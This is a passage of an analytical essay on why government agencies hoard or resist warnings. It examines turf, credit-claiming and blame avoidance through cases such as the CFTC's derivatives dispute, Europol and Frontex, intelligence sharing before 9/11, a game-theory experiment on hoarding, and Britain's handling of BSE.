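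Critics said the CFTC was the agency fighting for turf. *Are the CFTC's Days Numbered?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accused it of repeatedly seeking jurisdiction over swaps. Born's refusal to let the Working Group ask the questions fits that reading, but it also fits her own explanation that each regulator had to carry out its own legal duties. Rubin had taken much the same view in March 1998. Writing to Congress on the Working Group's behalf, he declined to study how dealers sold derivatives and said that each agency would continue to decide its appropriate role. Four months later, after the CFTC had taken up the task, he was asking Congress to have the Working Group study the whole market.

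### From the hedge fund rescue to the law of 2000

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund for very rich investors, nearly collapsed. Born testified about it to Congress on 1 October on behalf of the CFTC (1998). According to press reports, the fund had less than $1 billion of capital left and held derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion. Its largest creditors agreed to put in about $3.6 billion, in a rescue that the Federal Reserve organised. The CFTC had received daily reports on the fund's exchange-traded futures, but most of the fund's derivatives were reportedly traded privately, and no federal regulator received reports on those. In its concept release, the CFTC had asked whether regulators needed such reports.

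Evidence this strong should have persuaded anyone who objected because they thought the danger was imaginary. Rubin called for a study, but in the same month Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps, with limited exceptions, until 30 March 1999. The near-collapse did not settle whether a swap on company shares was legal, so people concerned about legal certainty had no reason to change their minds about the CFTC. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, a senator who had requested the Working Group's study said he had done so after the financial turmoil of 1998, and also because the CFTC seemed ready to regulate these contracts unilaterally.

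Born left office in June 1999. That November, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, recommended removing many private derivatives from the CFTC's jurisdiction. The recommendation was unanimous, so within five months of Born's departure the CFTC had agreed to give up jurisdiction she had defended. Wilson describes agency executives as protective of their turf, but Born's successors evidently did not think this part of it worth keeping.

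Congress broadly followed the advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000) lists legal certainty and lower systemic risk among the House bill's stated aims. The market's face value then grew from $95 trillion to $673 trillion by mid-2008. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, on which Born sat, concluded in 2011 that the act had freed these derivatives from virtually all oversight and was a turning point on the way to the crisis. Bill Clinton, who signed the act, has said that he and his advisers were wrong about derivatives. None of this shows why those advisers resisted Born in 1998.

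The outcome counts against the theory that the other regulators opposed Born to expand their own authority. She had warned that they would divide the CFTC's authority among themselves, but the law of 2000, which gave them an opportunity to do so, left most of the market with no new regulator. The outcome is consistent with Wilson's version of the turf explanation, in which an agency that values autonomy above growth may be content to keep a rival out of a field without wanting to regulate it itself. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the other regulators thought the market needed no regulator. Asked years later why they had resisted, Born cited free-market doctrine and a wish to keep the big banks happy. The evidence for a turf motive is most suggestive in Rubin's case and weakest in Greenspan's.

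### Europol and Frontex

A single dispute can't show when agencies fear conceding jurisdiction and when they don't. Busuioc's study helps because it compares two agencies that should have met the same resistance. Europol, founded in 1995, supports national police forces against cross-border crime. Frontex, founded in 2004, coordinates national border guards at the European Union's external borders. Governments regard both policing and border control as central to national sovereignty. National officials fill nearly all the seats on both agencies' boards, and neither agency can force a national service to cooperate.

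Busuioc found that police forces were reluctant to work with Europol, while border guards worked readily with Frontex. This finding is based on earlier studies, legal and policy documents, and 21 interviews with officials, including five current or former directors and deputy directors of the two agencies.

National police forces withheld information that Europol needed, even though they shared the same kind of material with each other. A House of Lords inquiry in 2008 heard that up to 80% of exchanges between pairs of countries took place outside Europol's formal systems. Personal trust may partly explain why the forces treated Europol differently, and one official said that what worked was "the old boys' network". But officials also described a fear that Europol would take over a case and solve it. Police forces earn their standing at home by closing cases, and a second body that could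 close them threatened their claim to a unique role.

Some officers were avoiding the extra work of a larger case rather than defending territory, as Wilson's rule about unwanted tasks predicts. One Europol official said that national investigators just wanted to close their cases, and that Europol might find leads in too many other countries if they sent in their data.

Border guards needed their neighbours more. Once most of the European Union had abolished checks at its internal borders, someone who slipped in through Greece might apply for asylum in Sweden. A Frontex director said that countries took part in joint operations partly because they had learned of risks they had not known about, which comes close to saying that they accepted warnings. They also gave up little authority by taking part, because the host country led each operation and the extra guards came from other national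 services and went home afterwards. One national official said "You're still in charge", and noted that Frontex did not suggest that it owned particular areas or problems.

Busuioc concluded that agencies resist another body that could do their job and take their standing, but welcome one that helps them do the job and leaves them in charge. She found a partial test of this within the Frontex case. When plans emerged to give Frontex its own border guards, national officials who had been content with the agency objected strongly, and one predicted that "the problem of Europol can become the problem of Frontex".

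Comparing two cases can't rule out other causes. Border services had a practical need for help that most police forces lacked, so they might have cooperated even with a body that threatened them. Much of the testimony about jealous police also came from people at Europol, who had an interest in blaming others for their empty databases. The objections to a Frontex guard corps are better evidence, because the need for help stayed the same and only the threat changed. But they were objections to a plan, so Busuioc could not yet observe whether cooperation would fall.

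Applied to a warning, her finding suggests that the receiver will ask what the sender could do next. A customs letter that lists the containers and leaves the port to move them should meet less resistance than one announcing that customs officers will come and open them. The CFTC could write binding rules, so its questions were closer to the second letter. Born tried to soften this by stating in the concept release that the CFTC expected to defer to other regulators wherever they already had adequate programmes, but the CFTC would have decided which programmes were adequate.

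## Credit and why an agency keeps a warning to itself

A customs letter that leaves the port to move the containers doesn't reduce the port's authority, but customs may lose the credit. The port manager can move the containers and tell the minister that he prevented a fire. If customs says nothing for a week, its own officers can seize the batteries and be photographed with them.

### Who gives credit, and for what

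The term credit-claiming comes from research on legislators. *Congress*, Mayhew's 1974 study of how members of the US Congress stay in office, defines it as acting to make someone who matters believe that one is personally responsible for a government action that person likes. When an agency claims credit, the claimant is the organisation or one of its offices, and the people who matter are mostly the president or minister, a few senior officials, and the legislators who set the budget.

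Mayhew argued that a claim of credit is worth making only if people will believe it. A congressman can take credit for a dam in his district, and may even get it for a dam he had nothing to do with, because voters expect congressmen to obtain dams. Hardly anyone will believe him if he claims to have curbed inflation, because too many other people worked on the problem and voters can't easily find out who did what. Mayhew made an exception for small audiences that follow the details. In the 1960s the postal unions watched the congressional post office committees closely, and gave money and volunteers to members who supported them on pay.

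Ordinary voters may not reward such claims. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) found that legislators' claims had no effect on their approval among constituents, probably because only about 1–5% of constituents subscribe to their member's newsletter or follow the member on social media. Senior officials are a much more attentive audience for agencies, since reading agency reports is part of their job.

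### Information as a trade secret

Sales's theory is that agencies hoard information because they compete for influence over this small audience and because they want autonomy. If the FBI gives the CIA information and the CIA uses it in a report that uncovers a plot, the White House may credit the CIA. The FBI then loses influence to a competitor, even though it collected the information.

Sales therefore compares intelligence to a trade secret. A fried-chicken chain's recipe is valuable only while other chains cannot copy it. If the chain publishes the recipe, it loses its legal protection against copying. An agency that shares information keeps its rights over it, but the information becomes less valuable to the agency, perhaps even worthless, once a rival has it too.

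The same reasoning makes it hard for agencies to swap information. Two private firms will trade if each expects to gain something. But influence is close to zero-sum, so the CIA would have to expect to gain more than the FBI. It can't judge this beforehand, because it doesn't know what the FBI has or how useful the CIA's files would be to the FBI. Sales concludes that cautious agencies decline the trade.

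Taken strictly, this argument implies that agencies would swap only when one of them had misjudged the exchange, because each would insist on gaining more than the other. Yet Sales himself describes them as working in something like a barter economy, though with fewer exchanges than would be useful. So they must want something besides beating each other, and many of their officials presumably want to stop attacks.

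Sales's own cases only modestly support the idea that agencies withhold information to keep the credit for it. Before September 2001, FBI investigators and New York prosecutors wanted the National Security Agency's intercepts of Osama bin Laden's satellite phone calls. The NSA shared them at first and then stopped. It gave in after the investigators planned to build antennas in Palau and on Diego Garcia to collect the calls themselves. Sales suggests that the NSA may have been protecting its dominance in reports based on foreign communications, but he also writes that it evidently withheld the intercepts to protect its sources and methods. The decision to give in fits the dominance motive quite well, because the NSA was about to lose its exclusive access to the calls. But the agency could equally have worried that a second set of antennas would reveal that the calls were being intercepted.

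Sales explains the CIA's silence about the al-Qaeda member who had entered the United States, the most famous case in the article, mainly by worries about control rather than credit. He suggests that the FBI might have taken over the investigation, that a public prosecution might have soured relations with the Saudi intelligence officials who had helped the CIA, and that the FBI might have complicated any attempt to recruit the man and his companion as double agents.

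### Six regions and one heroin route

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) provides better evidence because it quantified credit. *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) recounts James Q. Wilson's 1978 description of how the DEA divided its "buy money", the cash that agents used in drug investigations. Regions competed for it on the basis of their previous arrests, and more significant arrests earned more money.

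Wilson imagined an organisation that brings heroin from Mexico to Detroit, cuts it there, and sends it on to Boston or New York. Six DEA regions have an interest in the case. They would do best to pool what they know and go after the whole network. But a regional director who believes his budget depends on his arrest figures has a reason to keep his leads and informants to himself, in case they produce an arrest his office can claim.

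According to Herrera and colleagues, the scheme pushed the DEA towards catching street-level offenders, although most of its agents would have preferred bigger cases. The DEA then set up task forces drawn from several regions, but regional offices were reluctant to lend their best agents, and it was hard to decide who deserved credit when a task force succeeded.

Wilson knew the agency well from working for it as a consultant in the early 1970s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Investigators*, the book in which he described the scheme. In the passage that Herrera and colleagues quote, however, he explains what directors had an incentive to do but does not count the leads they withheld. Arrest figures mattered to federal narcotics agents long before the DEA existed. In 1930, a grand jury found that agents in New York had falsified their records to take credit for arrests by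 the city's police, according to the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy.

An arrest is like Mayhew's dam in that one office makes it and anyone can count it. Cordner and Scarborough (2010), in *Information Sharing*, describe the same incentive in American police departments, which celebrate good arrests but do not measure or reward producing information. Information that doesn't belong to a particular case has no file to go into. Officers tend to keep what they know and use it later to improve their own results.

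The six regions in Wilson's example all belonged to one agency, the DEA. The example therefore fails to show, on the same-message test, that the boundary between agencies matters, because Detroit would be withholding leads from its own colleagues in Boston. People compete for credit wherever their results are counted separately. A government that merged two rival agencies would gain little if the new agency still counted arrests by office. Herrera and colleagues note that the CIA's own operations and analysis branches have historically been fierce rivals.

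### Keep, share or refer

Herrera and colleagues turned stories like Wilson's into a mathematical model with two agencies and one project. The originator, the agency that starts with the project, can keep it, share it with the other agency (the partner), or refer it to the partner entirely. Each agency that then has the project decides whether to work on it. Working costs k and produces output equal to the agency's productivity, a number between 0 and 1.

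There are two kinds of reward. Every unit of output is worth m to each agency, whichever of them produced it, so m measures how much they care about the result. There is also a prize, worth β per unit of total output, which only one agency can win. The prize stands for credit. An agency that holds the project alone is certain to win it. If both hold the project, the originator's chance of winning is

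(1 + originator's output − partner's output) ÷ 2

Suppose the originator's productivity is 0.5 and the partner's is 0.1, with m = 1 and k = 0.1. If the originator shares, both agencies find it worthwhile to work, and they produce 0.6 together. The originator's chance of the prize is (1 + 0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or 70%. Its expected payoff is 0.6 for the result, plus 0.7 × 0.6 × β for the prize, minus 0.1 for the cost of working. If it keeps the project to itself, it expects 0.5 for the result, plus 0.5 × β for the prize, minus the same 0.1 cost.

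| Prize per unit of output (β) | Originator's payoff from sharing | Originator's payoff from keeping | Its choice | Joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | Share | 0.6 |
| 1.25 | 1.025 | 1.025 | Either | 0.6 or 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.40 | Keep | 0.5 |

Referring the project would bring the originator only 0.1, since the weaker agency would do all the work and take the prize.

Sharing adds 0.1 to the output, which is worth 0.1 to the originator however large the prize is. It also cuts the originator's expected winnings from 0.5β to 0.42β. Once β passes 1.25, this loss of 0.08β exceeds the gain, so the originator keeps the project to itself even though the partner would have improved it.

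The originator gains very little by hoarding. When β is 2, it gains 0.06, while the partner loses 0.36, getting 0.50 instead of the 0.86 it would get with sharing. Both would prefer to share if the partner could pay the originator a sum between 0.06 and 0.36. The model does not allow such payments, and Sales points out that intelligence agencies cannot sell each other information.

Originators of middling productivity are the most likely to hoard. With β still at 2 and the same weak partner, an originator with a productivity of 0.2 would share because it could produce so little alone (it gets 0.53 by sharing and 0.50 by hoarding). One with a productivity of 0.8 would also share, because it would probably win the prize anyway (2.33 against 2.30). Abolishing the prize would not necessarily help, because an agency may prefer to let the other do the work if the prize is too small.

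### The experiment

Herrera and colleagues tested the model on 192 people at Columbia University in autumn 2013. Each person played 60 rounds in anonymous pairs, with a new partner drawn at random each round from a group of eight. One player in each pair was the originator and chose whether to keep, share or refer the project. Whoever then had the project decided whether to work on it. The players earned real money from one round picked at random, and the instructions used neutral wording.

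The partner's productivity was always 0.95, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers held the total reward per unit of output constant and set the prize's share of it at 15%, 50%, 80% or 95%. They divided the prize between the players in proportion to their chances of winning, which made luck less important.

The model predicted hoarding in only one of the twelve combinations, where the originator was middling and the prize made up 95% of the reward. In that combination, originators kept the project 84% of the time. When the prize was 80% or less of the reward, middling originators kept it at most 8% of the time. Weak and strong originators kept it at most 9% of the time at every prize size.

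Hoarding reduced the players' joint earnings. Together they earned 89% of the maximum where the model predicted collaboration, and 31% where it predicted a turf war. Part of that difference arose because the originators in the collaborating pairs were more productive on average, but even with a middling originator, full cooperation would have earned about 73%.

This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive as the model predicts, but weaker evidence about agencies. The players were strangers, whereas two agencies may deal with each other for decades and can repay a favour or a slight. Hoarding also appeared only when the prize for winning made up nearly all of the total reward, although the threshold depends on the other numbers and is 38% in the worked case above. Nobody has measured how large the prize is for a real agency.

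### Leads and warnings

A lead is information that its holder can turn into a result, such as an arrest, while a warning requires someone else to act. In the model, an originator with zero productivity gets nothing by keeping a project. If it cares about the result at all, it will hand the project to any partner willing to work. Customs is tempted to keep quiet about the batteries because it can seize them itself, so its warning is also a lead. A weather service that expects a storm to flood the quay cannot move the containers and would get no credit for staying silent.

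A warning also gives a rival less credit to steal. If it proves false, nobody earns any. If it is right and the receiver acts in time, the harm doesn't happen, and the result may look like a false alarm. The port might find the batteries, but neither agency could prove that they would have burned, so a claim to have prevented a fire would be hard to believe, much like a claim to have curbed inflation. The sender has an easily believable claim only if it sent the warning, the receiver did nothing, and the harm followed.

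Agencies get some credit, though, before anyone knows whether a warning is right. According to Sales, intelligence analysts regard getting an item into the president's daily digest as a crowning achievement, and gripping summaries are the ones that get in. An agency therefore has a reason to keep a striking warning from its competitors until it has told the president itself. This could well explain delays in sharing warnings between agencies that report to the same person. It does less to explain why an agency wouldn't warn a port or an airline regulator, since neither competes for space in the digest.

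The way agencies award credit may do more damage earlier, by discouraging people from looking for dangers at all. The 9/11 Commission found in *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of its report, that the FBI generally measured performance by numbers of arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions. Long intelligence investigations might never produce any of these, so counterterrorism "was not career-enhancing". The Commission's *Staff Statement 9* adds that people in the FBI viewed counterterrorism as a backwater.

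The FBI also gave one field office charge of each whole investigation, and New York had all the bin Laden cases. The Commission found that other offices were often reluctant to put much energy into matters "over which they had no control and for which they received no credit". This evidence helps separate the effect of credit from that of mission essence, because all 56 offices belonged to the same agency and the subject was the same for each. It does not separate credit from jurisdiction, since the other offices also lacked control. Poor computer systems made things worse, and agents usually did not know what colleagues in their own office were investigating.

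In these cases nobody was withholding a finished warning. Before September 2001 the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States. Its success after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing may have made one seem less necessary. Within days agents traced the van that carried the bomb and arrested the man who had rented it when he came back for his $400 deposit. Prosecutors won a series of convictions. Some of the evidence pointed to a training camp on the Afghan border and to plotters who were not on trial, but the Commission found that the successful prosecutions led many people to underestimate the threat. It blamed a legal process designed to prove guilt and close cases, and did not accuse anyone of seeking praise. Even so, an agency that measures success by convictions gives its staff little reason to search closed cases for signs of future attacks.

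Cordner and Scarborough asked about warnings more directly. They put six invented situations to fourteen experts, ten of them from the police. In one, a citizen tells a Kentucky police officer that a soldier keeps rocket-propelled grenades in his garage and talks about how easy it would be to shoot down an airliner. Most of the experts thought the local police would pass this on to federal or military authorities. They were divided about another situation, in which a teenager plans to bomb an army recruiting station. Some expected the police to investigate alone, and the experts disagreed about whether to call the FBI or the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, which have fought over explosives cases for years. Both situations offer the police a good arrest as well as a warning, so the answers don't isolate the effect of credit, and fourteen people's predictions are weak evidence.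 Still, nothing in the answers suggests that police routinely keep quiet about a planned attack to get an arrest.

The desire for credit is therefore a better explanation for hoarded leads than for hoarded warnings. It may also explain why some warnings never get written, but in those cases the agency failed to notice the danger rather than withholding a warning.

### Paying agencies to share

Sales doubts that agencies will share information because a president asks them to. He lists remedies as a "deliberately provocative thought experiment" and endorses none of them. The one idea he rejects outright is ending agencies' claims to the information they collect. He compares it to replacing a village's private farms with one common field, where nobody has much reason to sow. His other proposals are meant to let the agency that collected the information benefit when others use it.

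The easiest reward to give an agency for sharing information is an acknowledgement. Intelligence reports already cite other agencies in footnotes, yet agencies still hoard information, so Sales infers that a footnote is not enough. Naming the supplying agency as a co-author would give it more prominent credit, but if ten agencies contributed, each would get only a small share.

He also suggests that agencies should have to publish their information to one another before they can claim any reward for it. They could enter it in a central register, or put summaries in an index that analysts everywhere could search. The director of national intelligence could keep unpublished reports out of the president's digest. Competition for a place there now encourages agencies to hoard information, but under this rule they would have to share it to compete. However, wider distribution could expose sources,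 and a breach would do far more harm if all the secrets were in one place.

The boldest proposal is a market in which agencies buy information from each other for cash. This would supply the payment missing from the model. But the two agencies in the model know exactly what sharing is worth to each of them, whereas a real buyer would know little more than the subject of the information before paying, and a real seller would not know what the buyer could do with it. Politicians might also reject the idea. The Pentagon quickly dropped a plan for a futures market in terrorist attacks after several members of Congress denounced it.

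Managers could also reward individual analysts for sharing information, by giving them cash bounties or promotions, and could judge them partly by how often other analysts cite their work, much as universities judge scholars. Sales thinks the bounties would have to be large, because sharing can damage an analyst's career.

Herrera and colleagues suggest withholding the prize from everyone unless output reaches a set level. In their worked example, a threshold of 0.55 would be enough, because the originator produces only 0.5 alone and would need its partner to win anything. However, some agencies might stop trying.

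Most of these remedies suit leads and analytical reports better than warnings. A citation count gives more credit to a report that fifty analysts find useful than to the customs letter, which needs only one reader at the port. Rewarding every warning would encourage false alarms, and the president's digest already tempts analysts to overstate tentative conclusions. Rewarding only the warnings that avert disasters would require proof that is rarely available. The port could certify that the customs letter was useful, but that would help customs win the inspection yard.

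## Blame and why an agency may prefer not to warn or be warned

The customs letter is dated, so if the containers burn, anyone can work out how long the port manager had to move them. For that reason, he might have preferred a phone call or no warning at all.

### What blame consists of

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, argued in *The Blame Game* (2011) that the wish to avoid blame shapes how governments explain themselves, divide responsibility and do their work. He defined blame as perceived avoidable harm combined with perceived responsibility. Both depend on what people believe at the time. A fire started by lightning, for example, doesn't look avoidable. If three organizations share the quay where a fire starts, people may agree that somebody should have prevented it without agreeing who.

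A warning adds to both parts. It shows that someone foresaw the harm, which makes the harm look avoidable, and it shows who knew.

Hood attributed much of officials' defensiveness to negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good, so that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. The American political scientist Kent Weaver had already applied this idea to politicians. Mayhew had described congressmen seeking credit for projects such as dams, but Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses. They pass the buck and find scapegoats. They also practise what he called agenda limitation, keeping an awkward choice from coming up at all, much as a manager does by asking customs not to put its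 worries in writing.

Weaver was writing about politicians and voters, but agencies answer to ministers and legislators, who seem to judge in a similarly lopsided way. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, the researchers Nielsen and Moynihan found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when it showed poor results.

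Hood sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three groups, and Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game* illustrates them. Presentational strategies change how people see an event, as when a press secretary gives a more favorable account of it or an official avoids public attention. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, as when a director hands a troublesome decision to an advisory board. Policy strategies change the work itself, often by giving staff a strict protocol to follow so that nobody has to defend a personal judgment.

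Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between anticipatory and reactive blame avoidance. A manager who tells reporters after the fire that the letter was unclear is reacting. If he had asked customs months earlier to phone instead of writing, he would have been anticipating blame, and an inquiry would have much less evidence to find.

Boerbaitz objects to the theory mainly because motives are so hard to prove. The director may have appointed the advisory board to escape blame, to get better decisions, or both. *On credit and blame* likewise objects that analysts often invoke these two motives without understanding them well. If every cautious act counts as blame avoidance, the theory explains nothing, so it needs predictions that could turn out false.

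### Why a receiver may not want the letter

Suppose the port manager puts the chance of a fire at 10%. On an invented scale, a fire would bring him 100 units of blame if the letter was on file, and 20 if nobody could prove that he knew. Moving the containers would bring him 8 units in either case, because it would delay ships and a prevented fire would look like a false alarm. If he leaves the containers where they are, his expected blame is 10 units with the letter on file, which is more than the 8 for moving them, but only 2 if nobody can prove that he knew.

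| What is on file | He leaves the containers | He moves them |
|---|---|---|
| The customs letter | 10 | 8 |
| Nothing | 2 | 8 |

He does best to move the containers if the letter is on file and to leave them if it isn't. The letter lowers the risk at which he will act from 40% to 8%, as customs wanted. But it also raises the lowest expected blame he can achieve from 2 to 8, so he would rather not receive it.

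After the letter arrives, he can still weaken its effect. He might refer it to the fire brigade to pass on the responsibility. Or he might reply that the danger is unproven and ask for a laboratory report, which would make a later fire look harder to foresee.

A careful manager with nothing to hide might ask for proof or refer the letter to another body. But the theory of blame avoidance predicts that a manager who wants to avoid blame will ask for proof and then not use it, or refer the letter to a body that has no power to move containers. He will also prefer his own staff to warn him in conversation rather than in writing, since a memo from his safety inspector would be as damaging as the letter in a court or a newspaper.

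The same-message test is therefore less decisive here than for jurisdiction. A manager who dodges warnings from both his own inspector and the customs service may be avoiding blame without any feeling of rivalry. The boundary between agencies can still matter, because he may be able to persuade his inspector to tone down a memo but cannot control what customs keeps in its files. He therefore has more reason to fear a letter from customs, even if he likes and trusts the people who wrote it.

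### What a sender risks

Suppose that customs officers had themselves approved the eleven false manifests. Warning the port would mean admitting the mistake and taking the blame at once, whereas if they said nothing, they would be blamed only if the batteries burned and someone traced the paperwork. An agency will therefore probably be slower to report a danger that arose in its own field than one that arose elsewhere. This is a problem because agencies usually know most about their own fields.

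Sales argues that individual intelligence officers avoid risks because their agencies can punish them more heavily than reward them. An analyst who disagrees with everyone and is wrong takes the blame alone, whereas he would have shared it if he had made the same mistake as his colleagues. Sales knew of no CIA analyst whom the agency had disciplined for joining the mistaken consensus on Iraq's weapons.

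An analyst who disagrees with his colleagues and is right might expect a large reward, but government pay depends mostly on seniority, and his colleagues may resent him. Sales gives the example of an FBI analyst who correctly predicted that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, might take part in an attack. The analyst does not appear to have been rewarded.

A warning that nobody else believes yet is an unorthodox opinion of this kind. If Sales is right, analysts will tend to withhold such warnings until their colleagues agree, so the warnings will come late.

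Passing information to another agency makes the imbalance worse. If the information leads to a breakthrough, the official who shared it gets thanks from the other agency and perhaps complaints from his own, which has lost some influence to a competitor. He can also expect personal blame if the other agency leaks the information to a newspaper or lets a foreign spy steal it.

An official may even fear prison for sharing information. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority faces up to a year in jail and the loss of his job. Sales imagines a homeland security official who knows about a chemical plant's weak points but hesitates to tell the local police because it isn't clear whether the law allows it. Officials who are unsure where the legal limit lies share much less than the law allows. In the 1990s an FBI supervisor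 warned that sharing information could be a "career stopper". Sales grants that this caution can be useful, since it also discourages unlawful surveillance.

Whole agencies can suffer in the same way. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee accused the CIA of years of illegal activity, including opening people's mail. Sales writes that the accusations, even without criminal convictions, left the agency with less money, influence and freedom to operate for a generation.

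Most of this argument is reasoning from incentives, supported by a few anecdotes. It also applies to some officials more than others. Sales suggests, for example, that officers who run covert operations may enjoy the risk. An official deciding whether to warn another agency also has to weigh the blame for speaking against the blame for staying silent, which can be severe if someone later proves that the official knew of the threat.

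An agency that fears the blame for silence may warn too often. Customs could write to the port about every odd manifest, saying that the goods "may present a fire risk", so that after any fire it could show it had warned the port. Customs could write these letters with little effort, but the port would have to read them all. A vague letter also protects the sender better than a precise one, because it fits more outcomes. The port's staff would soon learn to skim the letters, and reasonably so, because each false alarm is a reason to give the next letter less weight. When customs wrote about a danger it was sure of, the port would discount that letter too.

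### Mad cow disease and the health department

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle through feed made from animal remains. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food identified it at its own laboratory in late 1986. The ministry's veterinary service restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987, and the ministry did not bring in the Department of Health until March 1988. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in 2000.

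The ministry was responsible for cattle, their feed and much of food safety, so a new disease in beef would look like its own failure. An agency trying to avoid blame would be likely to keep quiet about such a disease.

A note that the chief veterinary officer, William Rees, sent to a junior minister in June 1987 gives this some support. Justice4Andy's *William Rees*, a page on the campaign website of a victim's family, quotes his fear that ill-informed publicity might lead to "hysterical demands for immediate, draconian government measures" and to other countries rejecting British exports. The family concludes that he deliberately hid information to protect the meat trade. The note does show that he wanted to limit publicity and expected trouble if it came. But he may have feared a panic without expecting to be blamed himself, and he did tell a minister about the disease.

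The Phillips Inquiry criticised the restriction on information, which had made it harder to find out how far the disease had spread. But it attributed the government's conduct mainly to what officials and ministers believed. Sheep had long suffered from a similar disease, scrapie, with no known harm to the people who ate them. Officials sincerely thought the risk from BSE was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied to the public, and it rejected the charge that the ministry had favoured farmers at the expense of consumers.

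This explanation is largely compatible with blame avoidance. In the port example, the manager's expected blame for doing nothing falls as the chance of a fire falls. An official who sincerely thought the danger to people was tiny had little reason to fear blame for staying silent, but good reason to fear blame for a scare that ruined beef exports. Belief and self-protection would have led him to the same decision. The convenience of the belief may have made it easier to hold, although the inquiry's findings can be explained without assuming so.

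Fear of publicity better explains why the ministry kept the news from the press than why it delayed telling the health department. A confidential letter to the chief medical officer would have alarmed the public only if it leaked. Officials may have feared a leak or expected doctors to insist on expensive precautions. They may also have regarded a cattle disease as work for vets, as mission essence would predict. The restriction covered the public as well as the health department, which counts against rivalry as the main reason.

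Events in early 1988 suggest that fear of blame can also encourage agencies to share a warning. Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, told the House of Commons that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants were concerned about a possible link with human health (Hansard, 2001). The ministry turned to the health department within weeks. Once ministers knew of the concern, they would have found it hard to explain later why they had not asked a doctor. But they also needed medical advice to decide what to do with sick cattle that were still being used for food. Brown was criticising ministers from the party that his had replaced in government, so his speech was itself an attempt to assign blame.

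The government then appointed a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. In Hood's terms this could be an agency strategy, since it made outside experts responsible for a hard judgment. It was also a sensible way to get advice about a disease that nobody understood. The working party reported in 1989 that the risk to people was remote, and government policy rested on that finding until March 1996.

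Southwood gave the clearest evidence of fear of blame in the affair. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reports his testimony that he had worried about "being pilloried for wasting public money". He also recalled the ministry's top official, Sir Derek Andrews, saying he hoped the working party's recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said no record supported it. Southwood was speaking ten years later, after his reassurance had proved wrong, so he had a reason to mention pressure from others. Despite his fear, the working party recommended slaughtering sick cattle, for which the government had to compensate farmers.

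The ministry's laboratory remained secretive long after 1988. In Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*, the epidemiologist Roy Anderson says that he had trouble getting data on the epidemic, which he blames on the laboratory, and that civil servants seemed very reluctant to ask outsiders for help in analysing the risk to human health. He says the laboratory was still refusing him some data in 1997, after a new government had taken office. By then the danger was public and the ministers with most to fear had gone, so habit, or government scientists' wish to publish their own results first, explains the secrecy at least as well as fear of blame does. Anderson was an outside scientist who thought the laboratory amateurish, so he was not a neutral witness.

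The BSE case is therefore good evidence that officials feared being blamed for over-reacting. It gives much less support to the more cynical prediction that they avoided the health department so that nobody could later prove what they knew. Supporting that prediction would require something like a note advising colleagues not to write to the chief medical officer because the letter might become public.

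### When blame makes agencies pass warnings on

In the port example, the manager acted on the letter because he feared blame. The same fear can lead an official to send a warning. A customs officer who has seen the manifests, and knows that his colleagues have seen them too, may decide that he is safest if he passes the problem to someone else. Hood saw some good in blame, since arguments over it can help to establish who is responsible.

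Whether an agency passes on a warning depends largely on whether anyone could later prove that it knew of the danger. Silence is risky if a dozen people have read the analysis and a copy is on file, but fairly safe if one analyst has a suspicion that he has not written down. The source of the danger also matters, because an agency can report someone else's failure with little risk to itself. Fear of blame should therefore make an agency quicker to give a well-documented warning about a danger outside its own field, and slower to give a tentative one about a danger within it. The ministry's early knowledge of BSE was tentative and concerned a danger within its own field.

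Blame also depends on how soon the harm appears. *The Politics and Governance of Blame* notes that long delays and many layers of government make it harder to say who was responsible. An official is under more pressure over batteries that may burn this week than over a disease that may take ten years to appear in people, by which time he will probably have retired.

An agency's response to a warning depends on whether it can avoid a record of receiving it or shift the responsibility to someone else. If it can do neither, fear of blame will push it to act, or at least to write down its reasons for not acting. If it can pass the warning to a third agency, it probably will, and agencies may keep passing it on without anyone acting on it.

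A disaster can change which mistake officials across a whole field fear more. Before September 2001, an American official who kept a name off the no-fly list had little to fear, while one who added thousands of names would have faced objections from the airlines. After the attacks, nobody wanted to be the person who had left out the next hijacker, which may be another reason the list grew so fast. The same fear encourages officials to list people on weak evidence, because most of the harm from a wrong listing falls on the innocent passenger.

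Officials may also overestimate the danger of accepting blame. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected leaders who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they seemed better leaders. The finding is less reassuring for an official such as a port manager, whom a minister can dismiss whatever the public thinks.

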